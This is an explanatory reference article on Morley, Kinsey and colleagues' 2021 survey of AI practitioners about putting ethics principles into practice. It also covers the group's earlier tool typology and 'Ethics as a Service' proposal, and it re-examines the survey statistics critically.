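# "Operationalising AI ethics: barriers, enablers and next steps" by Jessica Morley, Libby Kinsey and co-authors (2021)

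## The paper and the two earlier papers it builds on

*Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), by Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, studies why ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) so rarely shape the products that companies build. Its six authors surveyed 54 people who work on AI and interviewed six, asking what they understood by AI ethics, what obstacles they faced and what help they wanted. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper online on 15 November 2021 and included it in its 2023 volume. It is the third in a series by largely the same group, who wrote it to check an assumption made in the first two papers.

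By mid-2019 companies, governments and universities had published more than 80 guides to ethical AI. Over the next year, journalists still reported a series of questionable uses of AI in healthcare, policing, recruitment and education. In August 2020, for example, an algorithm for predicting A-level grades, the British school-leaving results that university places depend on, turned out to be highly discriminatory. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Morley and colleagues object to that way of talking because it treats software as good or bad by nature and hides the people who made the design decisions. They call these people "practitioners": the developers, engineers and designers who build AI systems.

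The many guides had little effect, partly because hardly anyone checks whether companies follow them. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, a later review, reports that the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch analysed more than 160 such documents and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Morley and colleagues put more weight on how abstract the guides are. A developer who reads that AI should be fair still has to decide which data to collect and which errors to tolerate, and the guides rarely help with those decisions.

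### The five principles

The guides overlap heavily. In 2018 Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher and a co-author of all three papers in the series, worked with colleagues on *AI4People*, a synthesis of the existing sets of principles. They condensed 47 principles into five, according to *Seen but overlooked*, a later article on animals in AI ethics. Four of the five match the standard principles of medical ethics, and explicability is the addition. A system that screens mortgage applications can illustrate all of them:

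- Beneficence (doing good): the lender can point to a real benefit for borrowers, such as quicker decisions.
- Non-maleficence (avoiding harm): the system keeps applicants' financial records private and secure.
- Autonomy: people keep the power to decide, so a loan officer can overrule the system.
- Justice: an applicant's sex does not lower her chance of a loan.
- Explicability: a rejected applicant can learn the real reason and find out who answers for it.

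Governments soon settled on much the same list. In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and six other states adopted a similar set of principles. Three days later a state-backed institute in Beijing published its own. The group nonetheless calls this consensus "fragile". The documents use different words for what may or may not be the same idea, and since none has legal force, a company can swap one set for another whenever that is convenient.

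Floridi has named several abuses that this looseness allows. Ethics shopping means picking principles to justify what a company already does. Ethics washing (called "bluewashing" in the 2019 paper) means making a product or company look more ethical than it is through misleading claims or superficial measures.

Morley and colleagues do not want to fix the looseness with rigid rules, because of a distinction that appears in all three papers. A speed bump slows every vehicle, including an ambulance on an emergency call. A speed camera lets the driver choose whether to slow down or accept the fine because the journey is worth it. Morley and colleagues call the camera's approach pro-ethical design, which makes people face an ethical choice without making it for them, and they want the same for AI developers.

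### Digital Catapult and the division of work

Three of the survey paper's authors, Libby Kinsey, Anat Elhalal and Francesca Garcia, worked at Digital Catapult, a UK innovation centre for advanced digital technology that supports start-ups. Jessica Morley, Marta Ziosi and Floridi were at the Oxford Internet Institute. Kinsey was Digital Catapult's lead technologist for AI and helped organisations build their AI capabilities responsibly, according to the speaker's note for her conference talk *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research* (Kinsey, 2019). She came to the field from finance. She spent ten years investing in British technology start-ups for a national venture capital fund, according to the events organiser CogX. In 2014 she went back to university to study machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data.

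According to the survey paper's contribution statement, Kinsey, Elhalal and Morley conceived the paper. Morley wrote the survey, designed the interviews and drafted the text. Garcia helped with the survey questions and finding participants, Ziosi helped recruit participants and analyse the interviews, and Floridi oversaw the research. Kinsey's part was therefore to help frame the question, and the findings are the group's joint work.

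The authors also declare ties to Digital Catapult, which employed three of them and paid for Morley's work on the paper. Floridi chaired its ethics advisory board, and only Ziosi has no declared tie. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but the authors were measuring demand for a kind of help that their funder was already offering to start-ups.

### "From What to How": a map of the available tools

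The series began with *From What to How* by Morley, Floridi and colleagues, which appeared online in December 2019 and was also funded by Digital Catapult. The title refers to the move from *what* ethical AI should be to *how* to build it. Tech workers seemed to want the "how", since 79% of those surveyed by the think tank Doteveryone said they would like practical resources to help them with ethical questions.

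The supply of tools was harder to judge. Vakkuri and colleagues had interviewed developers at five companies and found that they knew ethics might matter, but that their employers seemed to give them no tools for it. Morley and colleagues guessed that the tools existed in research papers but had not yet reached companies, so they reviewed the literature.

They searched Scopus, PhilPapers, Google and a preprint server in February 2019, and kept weekly alerts running until mid-July. The original searches returned over 1,000 results. They checked whether each one was relevant, whether a developer could act on it and whether it applied across industries, and ended with 425 sources. This total counts sources rather than tools, and it includes some pure theory and reading on moral philosophy that a journal reviewer had suggested.

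They then sorted what they found into a grid they call a typology. Its rows are the five principles, and its columns are seven stages of development borrowed from the UK data protection regulator: making the business case, design, obtaining data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. Each cell lists what the group later called translational tools, which are methods, question lists, document templates or software meant to turn a principle into a design decision.

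The published paper prints one row in full, for non-maleficence. A developer who followed it from left to right would meet these items:

1. Business case: seven principles of "privacy by design", such as making privacy the default setting.
2. Design: a step-by-step privacy impact assessment.
3. Data: code for a filter that passes on only the data the program needs.
4. Building: a tutorial on training models to withstand inputs that an attacker has crafted to fool them.
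5. Testing: a method for verifying that an autonomous system never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.
6. Deployment: questions for policy and legal advocates to ask before a public service adopts an automated system.
7. Monitoring: a procedure for auditing privacy against widely used standards, such as limits on what data a company collects.

The row illustrates both the value and the problems of the exercise. It has an entry for every stage, but the first "tool" is another list of principles, the sixth is for advocates rather than developers, and most of the row treats harm as a matter of privacy. The items also come from seven separate sources that nobody designed to fit together.

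The boundaries between rows are also loose. One reviewer asked why "protection of fundamental rights" is under beneficence rather than justice, and the authors concede the point and leave the question open. They wanted the tools to start arguments inside a team and never meant the grid as a checklist. A "nutrition label" for a dataset, for example, should prompt developers to ask whether they ought to use that data at all. Here they follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people arrive at sound norms by giving each other reasons until all can agree.

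The authors report three findings from the grid as a whole. The most visible is an overreliance on explicability. The grid is fullest where explicability meets testing, and many of the tools there are statistical methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Tools for beneficence are almost all in the planning stages. The authors give two reasons for the skew towards explicability. Explaining a model looks like a mathematical problem, so it attracts technical fixes, and explicability seems to serve the other four principles too, since people can hardly contest a decision they cannot understand. They object that explaining a decision with a table of statistical weights gives people no control over what a company infers about them.

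They also found that the tools protect individuals more than groups. Few gave developers a meaningful way to assess a system's effects on individuals, and even fewer its effects on society. Almost none were listed under deployment. Some tools produce "counterfactual" explanations, which tell people what would have changed the decision. In the authors' own mortgage example, a lender that turned down a woman because of her sex could truthfully tell her that a much higher income would have got her the loan, which would hide the discrimination.

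The last finding is that the tools were hard to use. The vast majority came with little help on how to use them, and the open-source code often had thin documentation and demanded a lot of skill. This is surprising, because the authors had screened their search results for whether developers could act on them, though presumably they screened generously. They also judged usability from the literature, without watching any developer try a tool, so the finding is an informed opinion and not a measurement. One consequence of poor usability, they argue, was that a company had no clear business case for spending time on a tool without evidence that it improved anything.

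The authors admit that they left out tools for particular industries and could not see the proprietary tools of consulting firms and other companies. Kinsey presented the typology in 2019 in a contributed talk at a workshop on AI for social good at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its stated purpose there was to help "practically-minded developers" and to point researchers to the empty cells.

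### "Ethics as a Service": who should do the ethical work

Filling the empty cells may not help much if most tools are hard to use and none has been shown to be useful. *Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) addresses this concern. The paper, which came out on 19 June 2021, makes a conceptual argument and contains no new data. Its authors include Jakob Mökander of Oxford but not Ziosi.

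The argument starts from the harsher view that almost all the tools in the typology are either too flexible or too strict. A tool that is too flexible lets a company choose whichever reading of "fair" suits it, which invites ethics washing. One that is too strict imposes a single reading from above, although people disagree about the right one and a hospital may need a different answer from a school. Morley and colleagues add that many tools diagnose a problem, such as a biased dataset, but offer little help in fixing it, and that practitioners tend to treat the tools as a one-off test. They want companies to review a system at three points instead: whether it is the right system to build (validation), whether the team is building it in the right way (verification), and whether it still works as it should after release (evaluation).

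The authors see the same kind of dilemma in choosing who runs those reviews. A company that writes its own principles and audits itself has an obvious conflict of interest. But outside auditors usually arrive after release, tend to examine parts of a system and not the whole, and may not see what matters because of trade secrets. If outsiders do all the ethical thinking, employees may also stop regarding it as their job.

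The proposed compromise borrows from cloud computing, in which customers rent computing over the internet. There are three usual arrangements:

- Infrastructure as a Service: the customer rents bare servers and storage and controls everything that runs on them. The ethical counterpart is a company that does all its own ethics, which the authors consider too flexible.
- Software as a Service: the customer uses a finished program that someone else manages, with little room to adapt it. The counterpart is an outside body that dictates the principles, the tools and the review, which they consider too strict.
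- Platform as a Service: the provider supplies the foundations and the customer builds its own software on top. Ethics as a Service copies this one.

Under the proposal, an independent board from several disciplines negotiates an ethical code with the people whom the company's systems may affect, sets the procedure for the three reviews, and draws up a list of approved tools. It also regularly audits the conduct of the whole company, not only the finished product. The company's own staff work out what each principle means for the product in hand, choose tools from the approved list, review their own work at the three points, and publish a record of what they decided and why. The board is independent in the sense that none of its members is an employee of the company, but they need to be able to see the company's documents, data and code, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary.

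The cloud computing analogy makes the division of labour easy to remember. It is weakest on money and power. A cloud customer chooses its provider, pays it and can leave. A company that could do the same with its ethics board would be engaging in another form of ethics shopping. The authors recognise much of this problem but leave open who should choose the board's members, whether anyone should pay them, whether the body that designs the process should also audit it, and who has the authority to stop a harmful product. Without an answer to the last question, the board may only be able to advise.

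In the preprint, Morley and colleagues wrote that dividing responsibility in this way "will overcome many" of the existing limitations, but they changed "will" to "may" in the published version. They say that whether it works in practice "is yet to be seen". At the time, Digital Catapult was running a partial pilot built around its own ethics framework for start-ups.

### What the survey paper set out to test

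Both earlier papers assume a willing audience. *Operationalising AI ethics* makes the assumption explicit, stating that all practitioners know AI has ethical implications, understand why they matter and are actively trying to respond. Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors call this a simplification and say they do not know whether it is true. The proposals in both earlier papers depend on it. If developers do not care about ethics, they will not consult a catalogue of tools, however complete, and the staff's half of Ethics as a Service will turn into paperwork.

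So the group asked practitioners what they understand about the need to turn principles into practice, what motivates them to do it, what barriers they meet, and what help they want. The answers bear on the assumption, as 91% of respondents called ethical design very important, though many seemed to have little more than data protection in mind.

The survey answers cannot show whether the typology or Ethics as a Service works. The authors did not watch anyone use the typology or compare companies that had an ethics board with those that didn't. A trial of the service would have been difficult anyway, because the journal received the survey paper on 31 May 2021, nineteen days before *Ethics as a Service* appeared.

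| Paper | Question | Evidence | Output | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From What to How* (2019) | Which tools exist for applying ethics at each stage of development? | Literature review of 425 sources | Typology of five principles by seven stages | Practitioners know and care about ethics, and lack only usable tools |
| *Ethics as a Service* (June 2021) | Who should be responsible for ethical work? | Conceptual argument, no new data | A division of tasks between an independent board and company staff | Companies will accept such a board, and it will change what they build |
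| *Operationalising AI ethics* (November 2021) | What do practitioners understand and want, and what drives or stops them? | 54 survey responses and six interviews | Account of barriers and motives, with recommendations | The help practitioners ask for is help they would use, and it would lead to better products |

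## What the survey and interviews found

Morley and colleagues had four research questions, on practitioners' understanding, motives, barriers and need for help. They combined a survey with interviews because they judged that neither studying a single method in depth nor reviewing earlier research would give results that were "generalisable enough". By the end of the paper they describe the findings as those of a pilot study, which better fits 54 survey responses and six interviews.

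### How the group collected its evidence

The authors posted a link to an online questionnaire on social media and relevant mailing lists. The main survey questions correspond roughly to the four research questions:

- Understanding: which of 15 principles, from privacy to solidarity, does your company claim to follow?
- Motives: what are the benefits of developing AI products ethically?
- Barriers: what are the disadvantages, who in your company should be responsible, and do you agree with six statements about ethics in your own job?
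- Help: which of nine resources, such as codes of conduct and technical toolkits, have you used, and which would you find helpful?

Morley and colleagues call this a snowball sample, in which participants lead researchers to further participants. The term is loose. Handcock and Gile (2011), in *On the Concept of Snowball Sampling*, trace it to researchers in the 1940s who asked people who influenced them and then interviewed the people they named. A link on social media is closer to an open invitation. Neither method is random. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, point out that snowballing also favours well-connected people, but add that researchers shouldn't dismiss non-random samples, which often suit interview studies well.

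The larger problem is that developers who find ethics tedious will probably ignore a survey about it. The group wanted to check its earlier assumption that practitioners care about ethics, and a sample of volunteers is badly suited to that.

The authors deliberately selected six people to interview. They found start-up staff through Machine Intelligence Garage, which Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) describes as its flagship programme for giving young AI companies computing power and business support. They reached people at big technology companies through the organisation AI for People, and also interviewed people from the public sector. They don't report how many of the six came from each group. Each video call lasted between 20 and 60 minutes and covered a set list of topics, with room for follow-up questions. The authors then used thematic analysis, sorting what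 people said into recurring themes.

Morley and colleagues took notes instead of recording the calls, which may not be a serious weakness. In *Conducting in-depth interviews with and without voice recorders*, Rutakumwa, Mugisha and colleagues (2019) compared 60 interview transcripts with accounts that the interviewers had written from notes and memory. The accounts were half as long but captured the main themes about as well. Those interviewers each had more than 20 years of experience and usually wrote up their notes the same day, but one account still gave a figure of 100% where the speaker had said 90%. Morley and colleagues don't report who took their notes or how soon they were written up, so their short quotations may not be word for word.

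### Respondents value ethics, perhaps in a narrow sense

Ninety-one percent of respondents called ethical design very important (49 people, if all 54 answered). Respondents most often named better social impact as a benefit (46%, or 25 people), just ahead of consumer trust and satisfaction (43%, or 23 people).

"Operationalising AI ethics: barriers, enablers and next steps" concludes that many respondents had little more than data protection in mind. The evidence is the question about principles, where privacy and security came top at 41% and autonomy and solidarity came last at 7%, or four people. But the question was which principles the respondent's company *claims* to follow. A developer who understands autonomy well could correctly report that her employer never mentions it, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what staff understand.

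The interviews better support the claim. Interviewees repeatedly defined ethical AI as "AI that isn't biased", which Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors attribute to news coverage of discriminatory algorithms. This definition is also narrow, but it focuses on bias, while the survey answers lean towards privacy.

Morley and her co-authors infer from the prominence of privacy that the law is practitioners' main motive. They reason that companies must pay for data protection, while nothing forces them to pay for the vaguer aim of doing good. This guess is plausible, but legal compliance does not appear among the benefits in their chart, and respondents most often chose social impact.

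Cost was a barrier for both survey respondents and interviewees, who found it hard to justify the extra time and money without a clear return. Seventeen respondents named added cost as a disadvantage of ethical design. Of these, 14 (82%) also thought it improves consumer trust and ten (59%) thought it improves customer loyalty. Morley, Kinsey and their colleagues suggest that more trust will eventually bring enough profit to pay for the ethical work, but they have no data on profits.

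### Respondents disagree about who is responsible

Most respondents felt reasonably confident about designing products ethically when the decisions were theirs. They agreed much less about who should be responsible for this in their company. Thirteen people (24%) said everyone should be, and seven (13%) named the executive team.

Morley and colleagues treat the low figure for executives as a sign that practitioners lack support from above. That reading is doubtful because the answer "everyone" includes executives. If no one ticked both answers, 20 of the 54 respondents (37%) gave executives some responsibility. They also asked who *should* be responsible, and people can disagree about that while knowing exactly who is responsible where they work.

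The six statements about the respondent's own job are more direct evidence. Fewer than two-thirds of respondents knew whom to approach with an ethical concern, expected anyone to listen, or had enough time to think about the ethical implications of their work. Digital Catapult heard similar complaints in 2020 at three workshops with staff from established organisations such as Rolls-Royce, the BBC and Arm. Its report, *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021), describes "general frustration" there about unclear regulations and responsibilities. Digital Catapult also funded the survey paper, so the workshops are not fully independent support, but most of these companies were very different from start-ups.

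Half of the respondents agreed that they would leave their job if they were "uncomfortable" about the ethics of a product. In the text, the authors change this to having "significant ethical concerns", which is a different threshold. The respondents were also predicting what they would do in a hypothetical case, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than resigning.

Survey respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising ethical concerns, but interviewees said the opposite. They stressed that people who feel responsible but lack backing from senior leaders and a proper whistleblowing policy risk retaliation and burnout. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in December 2020 followed a dispute over a research paper.

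"Operationalising AI ethics" notes the contradiction but doesn't explain it. The gloomier answers came from the interviews, though people might be expected to be more guarded with an interviewer than with an anonymous form. The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises in its guide to good practice (AAPOR, 2022) that online surveys may draw more honest answers on sensitive topics for this reason. Perhaps the six interviewees had worse employers, or were talking about the industry and the Gebru case more than about their own jobs. Both accounts could also be true. Someone can feel comfortable raising a concern with a colleague and still doubt that it will do any good, or fear what would happen if they pressed it.

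### Respondents want more help than they use

Morley and colleagues found a gap between the resources practitioners have and those they would find useful, and it was widest for practical resources. Ethical design specifications had been used by 13% of respondents (seven people), while 28% (15 people) said they would be useful. For codes of conduct, 20% (11 people) had used them and 24% (13 people) said they would be useful.

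"Operationalising AI ethics" states that "in all instances" the share with access to a resource was "far smaller" than the share who wanted it, but in at least one case the difference was only two people. The paper also confuses use with access. The survey asked what respondents had used, but the chart labels their answers "Have available". Later, the paper states that most practitioners "do not have access to ethics frameworks", although by its own count more than 80 ethics guides were already publicly available. The figures can't distinguish developers who have never opened a free toolkit from those who need one that nobody has made.

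Demand for the resources was also modest. Each was ticked as useful by fewer than a third of respondents, even though nine in ten had called ethical design very important.

The interviewees were tired of high-level principles. They said the number of frameworks confused them, and complained that these rarely define their terms or explain how to adapt the frameworks to different settings. One said the result made AI ethics feel "tick-boxy" and "buzzwordy". Another said that people wanted to do the right thing but "just don't know what that is or how to do it". Several would have preferred enforceable standards if they were relatable and practical, and one asked for detailed examples of excellent work to compare with their own.

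### Few respondents have used outside checks

Only three respondents (6%) had used an external ethics audit. The authors suggest that audits were still a new idea, that nobody had agreed what an auditor should check, and that start-ups may not be able to afford them. These explanations are plausible, but respondents weren't asked why they hadn't used an audit.

Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors present the finding as an "increasing need" for external accountability. A single survey can't show an increase, and low use is not in itself evidence of need. Their case for outside checks comes from their wider argument about ethics washing and from the interviews, in which several people proposed compulsory insurance against ethical harms.

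### How far the numbers can be trusted

The authors acknowledge that their sample is small and use the figures only to describe it. They report no margins of error, so the intervals below were calculated for this reference. They use the Wilson method, which *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends for small samples. A 95% Wilson interval is the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the survey result.

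Take the 15 people who wanted design specifications. The observed share, *p*, is 15/54 = 0.278, the sample size, *n*, is 54, and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The formula in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a US government statistics handbook, then gives:

- Centre: (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.293
- Half-width: *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.116

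The interval therefore runs from about 18% to 41%. For the seven people who had used design specifications, it runs from about 6% to 24%. The same method gives about 80% to 96% for the respondents who called ethical design very important, and about 2% to 15% for those who had used an audit. The broad pattern of high concern and few audits would still hold with this much uncertainty, but most of the finer comparisons would not.

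These intervals are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a random sample. AAPOR (2016) warns that any such figure for a non-random sample depends on the sample being roughly unbiased, which readers can rarely check. If people who care about ethics were much more likely to answer the survey, the true share who call it very important could be well below 80%.

The two intervals for design specifications are also hard to compare because the same 54 people answered both questions. McNemar's test, the right one for paired answers, uses only the people whose two answers differ, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. If all seven users also ticked "useful", eight people ticked "useful" without having used specifications, and nobody had used them without ticking "useful". Chance alone would produce a gap that lopsided about 0.4% of the time, using the version of the test that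 Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake recommend in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013). If none of the seven ticked "useful", the figure is about 9%, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. So even the paper's clearest example of unmet demand may or may not pass a standard test.

Some people also seem to have skipped questions. The paper lists 15 respondents from start-ups, six from small and medium-sized companies, nine from large corporations and ten from the public sector, which adds up to only 40 of the 54 respondents. It also gives the start-up share as 36%, but 15 out of 54 is 28%. The 36% would fit if only 42 people gave an employer type and two of them chose a category that the paper doesn't list.

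If a dozen people skipped other questions too, percentages out of 54 would be too low. For example, the 13 people who held everyone responsible would be 31% of 42. The cost figures also suggest that people skipped questions. Of the 23 people who named consumer trust as a benefit, 14 were among the 17 who named extra cost, so only nine of the other 37 respondents named trust. People who worry about cost may really be more hopeful about trust, but it is at least as likely that many of the 37 left both questions blank.

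A fuller account of the survey could settle this. Eysenbach's *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys* (2004) lists what researchers should report about online surveys, including when the survey ran, which mailing lists they used, how they treated incomplete questionnaires and how they stopped people from answering twice. Morley and colleagues report none of these, though they say the survey results may be available on request.

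Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors acknowledge several other limits. All six interviewees worked in the UK, and they did not cover every industry or role. The researchers did not try to recruit a diverse group, so they could not examine how discrimination affects who dares to speak up. They also found more confusion about the meaning of "AI ethics" than they had expected, and worry that participants misunderstood some questions and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

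The paper's ties to Digital Catapult make that last worry more serious. The start-up interviewees came from Digital Catapult's support programme, so they were talking to researchers connected with an organisation that was helping their companies. A wish to please could have led them to overstate both their concern for ethics and how much help they wanted.

### Reported barriers and inferred enablers

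The evidence for the barriers is very different from the evidence for the enablers. Practitioners described the barriers from their own experience, while the enablers include both what interviewees asked for and what the authors worked out themselves.

| Barrier that people reported | Who reported it | Proposed enabler | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost without a clear return | Survey respondents and interviewees | Consumer trust that eventually raises profit | The authors |
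| Too many vague frameworks | Interviewees | Enforceable standards and detailed case studies | Interviewees |
| Fear of retaliation | Interviewees | Backing from senior leaders and whistleblowing policies | Interviewees |
| Fear of retaliation | Interviewees | Trade unions or a professional register | The authors |

The proposal about unions goes furthest beyond the evidence. The authors support it by noting that half of respondents said they would leave over ethical discomfort and that 39% thought ethical design helps to keep staff satisfied, but neither figure is about unions. They may be right that workers who organise can raise concerns more safely. They mention the union that Google employees had recently formed, but offer no evidence of what it had achieved.

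The interviewees' requests have a firmer basis because interviewees knew their own difficulties, but they were still predicting what would help. The study did not test whether giving a team case studies, a standard or a whistleblowing policy led it to design anything differently.

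## The recommended next steps and the start-up experience behind them

Morley and colleagues recommend some steps that would change the technology industry's culture over many years, through teaching, public debate and policy. Other steps would change how development teams work now. They say they drew on their own experience as well as the survey and interviews, and much of the practical advice matches what Digital Catapult was already doing with start-ups.

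### Why the authors want more than law

Several interviewees had asked for enforceable standards. Morley and colleagues agree that legislation would make ethical work easier to justify to shareholders, but they don't expect it to be enough. They argue that developers also need ethics to decide what they should do among the options the law allows. One company in Digital Catapult's start-up programme, for example, had an app that an app store had approved for teenagers, and the company made sure the app did not promote drinking, smoking or gambling. An age rating can't settle whether to promote even harmless-looking products to teenagers, and Digital Catapult's advisers discuss that question with start-ups too.

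Laws are also slow. Legislators tend to act only after practitioners have repeatedly faced the same unclear case and their bad decisions have harmed society. Until then, practitioners have to use their own judgement.

This explains why companies need ethics but not why they would pay for it. Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors concede that no company in a competitive market can afford the extra cost alone, and they want some mechanism other than law to make ethical design enforceable. But most of their recommendations are voluntary or would need a law.

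### Changing the culture

"Operationalising AI ethics" recommends compulsory ethics courses for everyone training in data science, computer science or engineering, modelled on the teaching of medical ethics. The courses would be practical, with exercises in empathy and critical thinking. One aim is to stop students from confusing "is" with "ought". For instance, a model may correctly learn that lenders have usually rejected people from a certain district, but that doesn't mean lenders should keep rejecting them. The paper gives no evidence that such courses change what graduates build, and a course can't give an employee more time or a supportive manager.

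Morley and colleagues also recommend that researchers work with journalists and public engagement specialists to replace abstract principles with plain questions. Their three suggested questions, which include "is this the right solution for the problem?", match the three reviews in Ethics as a Service. A developer or a member of the public can discuss them without knowing what "non-maleficence" means.

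Morley and colleagues advise policymakers to stop using the Collingridge dilemma as an excuse for inaction. The dilemma, named after the British academic David Collingridge, is that lawmakers could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so many people and companies depend on it that change is difficult. A government that accepts this reasoning may conclude that it can do little at any point, which leaves technology companies with too much influence. Morley and colleagues reply that some effects are foreseeable and the others rarely arrive suddenly, so lawmakers can correct course early, while it is still fairly easy.

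Events in the EU have since given both sides some support. *Operationalising AI ethics* praised the European Commission for proposing an AI law in 2021, and the resulting AI Act came into force in August 2024. Less than two years later, the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers had missed this problem in the original Act, but they were still able to act after these systems came into widespread use.

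For governments that aren't ready to pass a full AI law, the paper lists interim measures:

- requiring AI companies to have a whistleblowing policy that outsiders can audit
- developing insurance against harm from algorithms
- encouraging a more diverse workforce
- changing copyright law so that companies can share code for error-checking without losing their rights to it

The interviewees who proposed compulsory insurance thought it would lead companies to assess and review their systems regularly, as makers of medical devices do. One interviewee proposed making insurance a condition of running an AI company. Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors do not judge whether this is feasible. One difficulty is that insurers must price the risk, which is much harder for an unfair loan decision than for a faulty pacemaker.

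### Changing the daily work

One interviewee said that ethics fails when it becomes "something else to do". Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors therefore want to build ethics into teams' existing work. Software such as Jira, which many developers use to track tasks, could prompt a team to discuss a particular question at a particular stage. Ethics review would become as routine as code review, in which a colleague reads new code before it goes into the product.

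The paper doesn't address whether an ethics reviewer would have the same authority as a code reviewer, who in many teams can refuse to approve faulty code until its author fixes it. Ethics review will be much weaker than the code review it imitates if the reviewer can only comment. If she can block a release, the company has to decide who may overrule her.

Morley and colleagues also want designers to extend user research from what users need to how a product affects them. An app that keeps people scrolling may meet a need for entertainment and still make them lose sleep. Consequence scanning, a method from Doteveryone, can help teams think through the effects of what they build.

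Their other practical proposal is for detailed case studies of excellent ethical design, including its effect on the product's success. Developers would write them with the people the system affects. The case studies would give one interviewee the examples of good work she wanted to compare with her own, and might help with the complaint about cost. A collection of successes could mislead, though, because readers would not learn how often the same methods had failed elsewhere.

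### The four levels of the Digital Catapult Ethics Framework

The authors' main example of a practical framework is their own. In July 2018 Digital Catapult (2018) announced an independent ethics committee, chaired by Floridi, for its start-up programme, Machine Intelligence Garage. One group oversaw the development of principles and tools, while another worked directly with the start-ups. The committee launched its framework the same year.

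The paper describes four levels that lead from a general principle to something a developer can run. The right-hand column shows one path through them for an imaginary start-up that scores loan applicants.

| Level | Contents | Loan-scoring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The five principles | Non-maleficence |
| 2 | Seven working concepts | "Use data responsibly" |
| 3 | Questions for discussion | Has the team examined and documented possible biases in the data, and does it have a plan to reduce them? |
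| 4 | Practical tools | A Python library that looks for bias in data |

The seven concepts are being clear about benefits, managing risks, using data responsibly, being worthy of trust, promoting diversity, communicating openly and considering the business model. Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* has 79 questions under these headings, 18 of them about data. The links between levels are not strict. For example, the question about bias also appears under diversity, which the paper connects to justice.

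Suppose the start-up turns the question about bias into a Jira task that someone must complete at the data stage, before the team trains a model. A developer runs the library on past loan records and finds that lenders approved fewer applicants from some racial groups. The team discusses whether the model should use race, decides to leave it out, and records the reason, who agreed and when to check the results. If a customer or regulator later asks about the decision, the company can explain it.

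Different teams could reach opposite answers about whether to include race in a model. Morley and colleagues suggest that leaving race out of a credit model might prevent discrimination, but a medical model may need it to be accurate, and leaving it out could harm patients.

Even the credit decision is complicated, because a postcode can act as a stand-in for race, and the start-up will struggle to detect this if it has no data on race. A 2026 European Union amendment lets developers of many kinds of AI use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases where other data won't do, and they must delete it afterwards. So the start-up might keep race out of the model but use it, under strict controls, to test the model for bias.

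### Discourse ethics and who takes part

Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors base the third level on discourse ethics, Habermas's idea of reasoned agreement. On this view, a decision is legitimate because the discussion behind it was open and fair, not because it matches an answer fixed in advance.

Morley and colleagues prefer this to fixed rules because people in a democracy can reasonably disagree about values, and because the right priority depends on the setting. In a public health emergency, justice for the whole population may outweigh an individual's autonomy, but ranking them that way could be highly unethical in other settings. They compare ethics frameworks to guardrails, which keep a team within the limits society sets without fixing its exact route.

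Habermas's standard is hard for a start-up to meet. A company with a launch date can't keep talking until everyone agrees, and its founders have far more power than its customers. Digital Catapult describes consultations between a start-up and two committee members, but doesn't mention anyone who might be refused a loan or misdiagnosed. The survey paper's conclusion partly addresses this gap by recommending oversight by members of the public, especially from marginalised groups.

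### What happened when start-ups used the framework

In April 2020 Digital Catapult reported on its first years of work with the framework. More than 35 start-ups had been through an initial consultation, in which two advisers discussed the ethics of the product with the company. The advisers had no power to reject anyone, which Digital Catapult believes made the conversations more candid. Some companies then began a year-long "deep dive" review, following a plan with stages and milestones. Two of these reviews had finished and six were under way.

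The advisers often found that start-ups equated using data responsibly with complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some said they had nothing to discuss because they held no personal data. Others said only that they complied. Both answers leave out questions such as whether the training data suits the people the company will use the system on. The survey answers suggested the same narrow focus.

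In other cases, the discussion went well beyond compliance. At one manufacturing site, software notified employees and asked for their consent when a manager added them to an application. The advisers pointed out that a worker may not feel free to refuse an employer. Founders also worried about losing control of their products, and advisers asked them what would happen to their data and software if a company with different values bought the business.

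Start-ups welcomed the framework but asked for help using it. They wanted to know who should be responsible for each item, since the person who checks a dataset for bias is unlikely to be the one who reviews hiring. Some needed more guidance on which issues to tackle first, which is understandable given that the framework has 79 questions and some start-ups had fewer than five staff.

The report is good evidence of the problems start-ups raised, but much weaker evidence that the framework solved them. Digital Catapult was assessing its own programme. It had no comparison group of similar start-ups without advice, and it did not measure whether any product became fairer or safer. It reports that "positive impacts are already being seen", but supports this mostly with enthusiastic feedback from companies that were also receiving computing power and business help. Some start-ups had turned down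 projects they thought would be unfair, but Digital Catapult does not say that its advice was the reason. In the foreword, Floridi warns readers not to generalise from UK start-ups to larger organisations or other countries.

### Larger firms depend on other companies' AI

The working group behind Digital Catapult's 2020 workshops gives some idea of how larger organisations differ from start-ups. Its listed members came from Arm, the BBC, the Guardian, Koa Health, Rolls-Royce and Thales. AI was not their main business, and they often bought or combined systems made by others. A manufacturer that buys a model may not know where the training data came from, whereas a start-up that builds its own can at least inspect the data. Members were reluctant to take responsibility for systems they did not fully understand or control.

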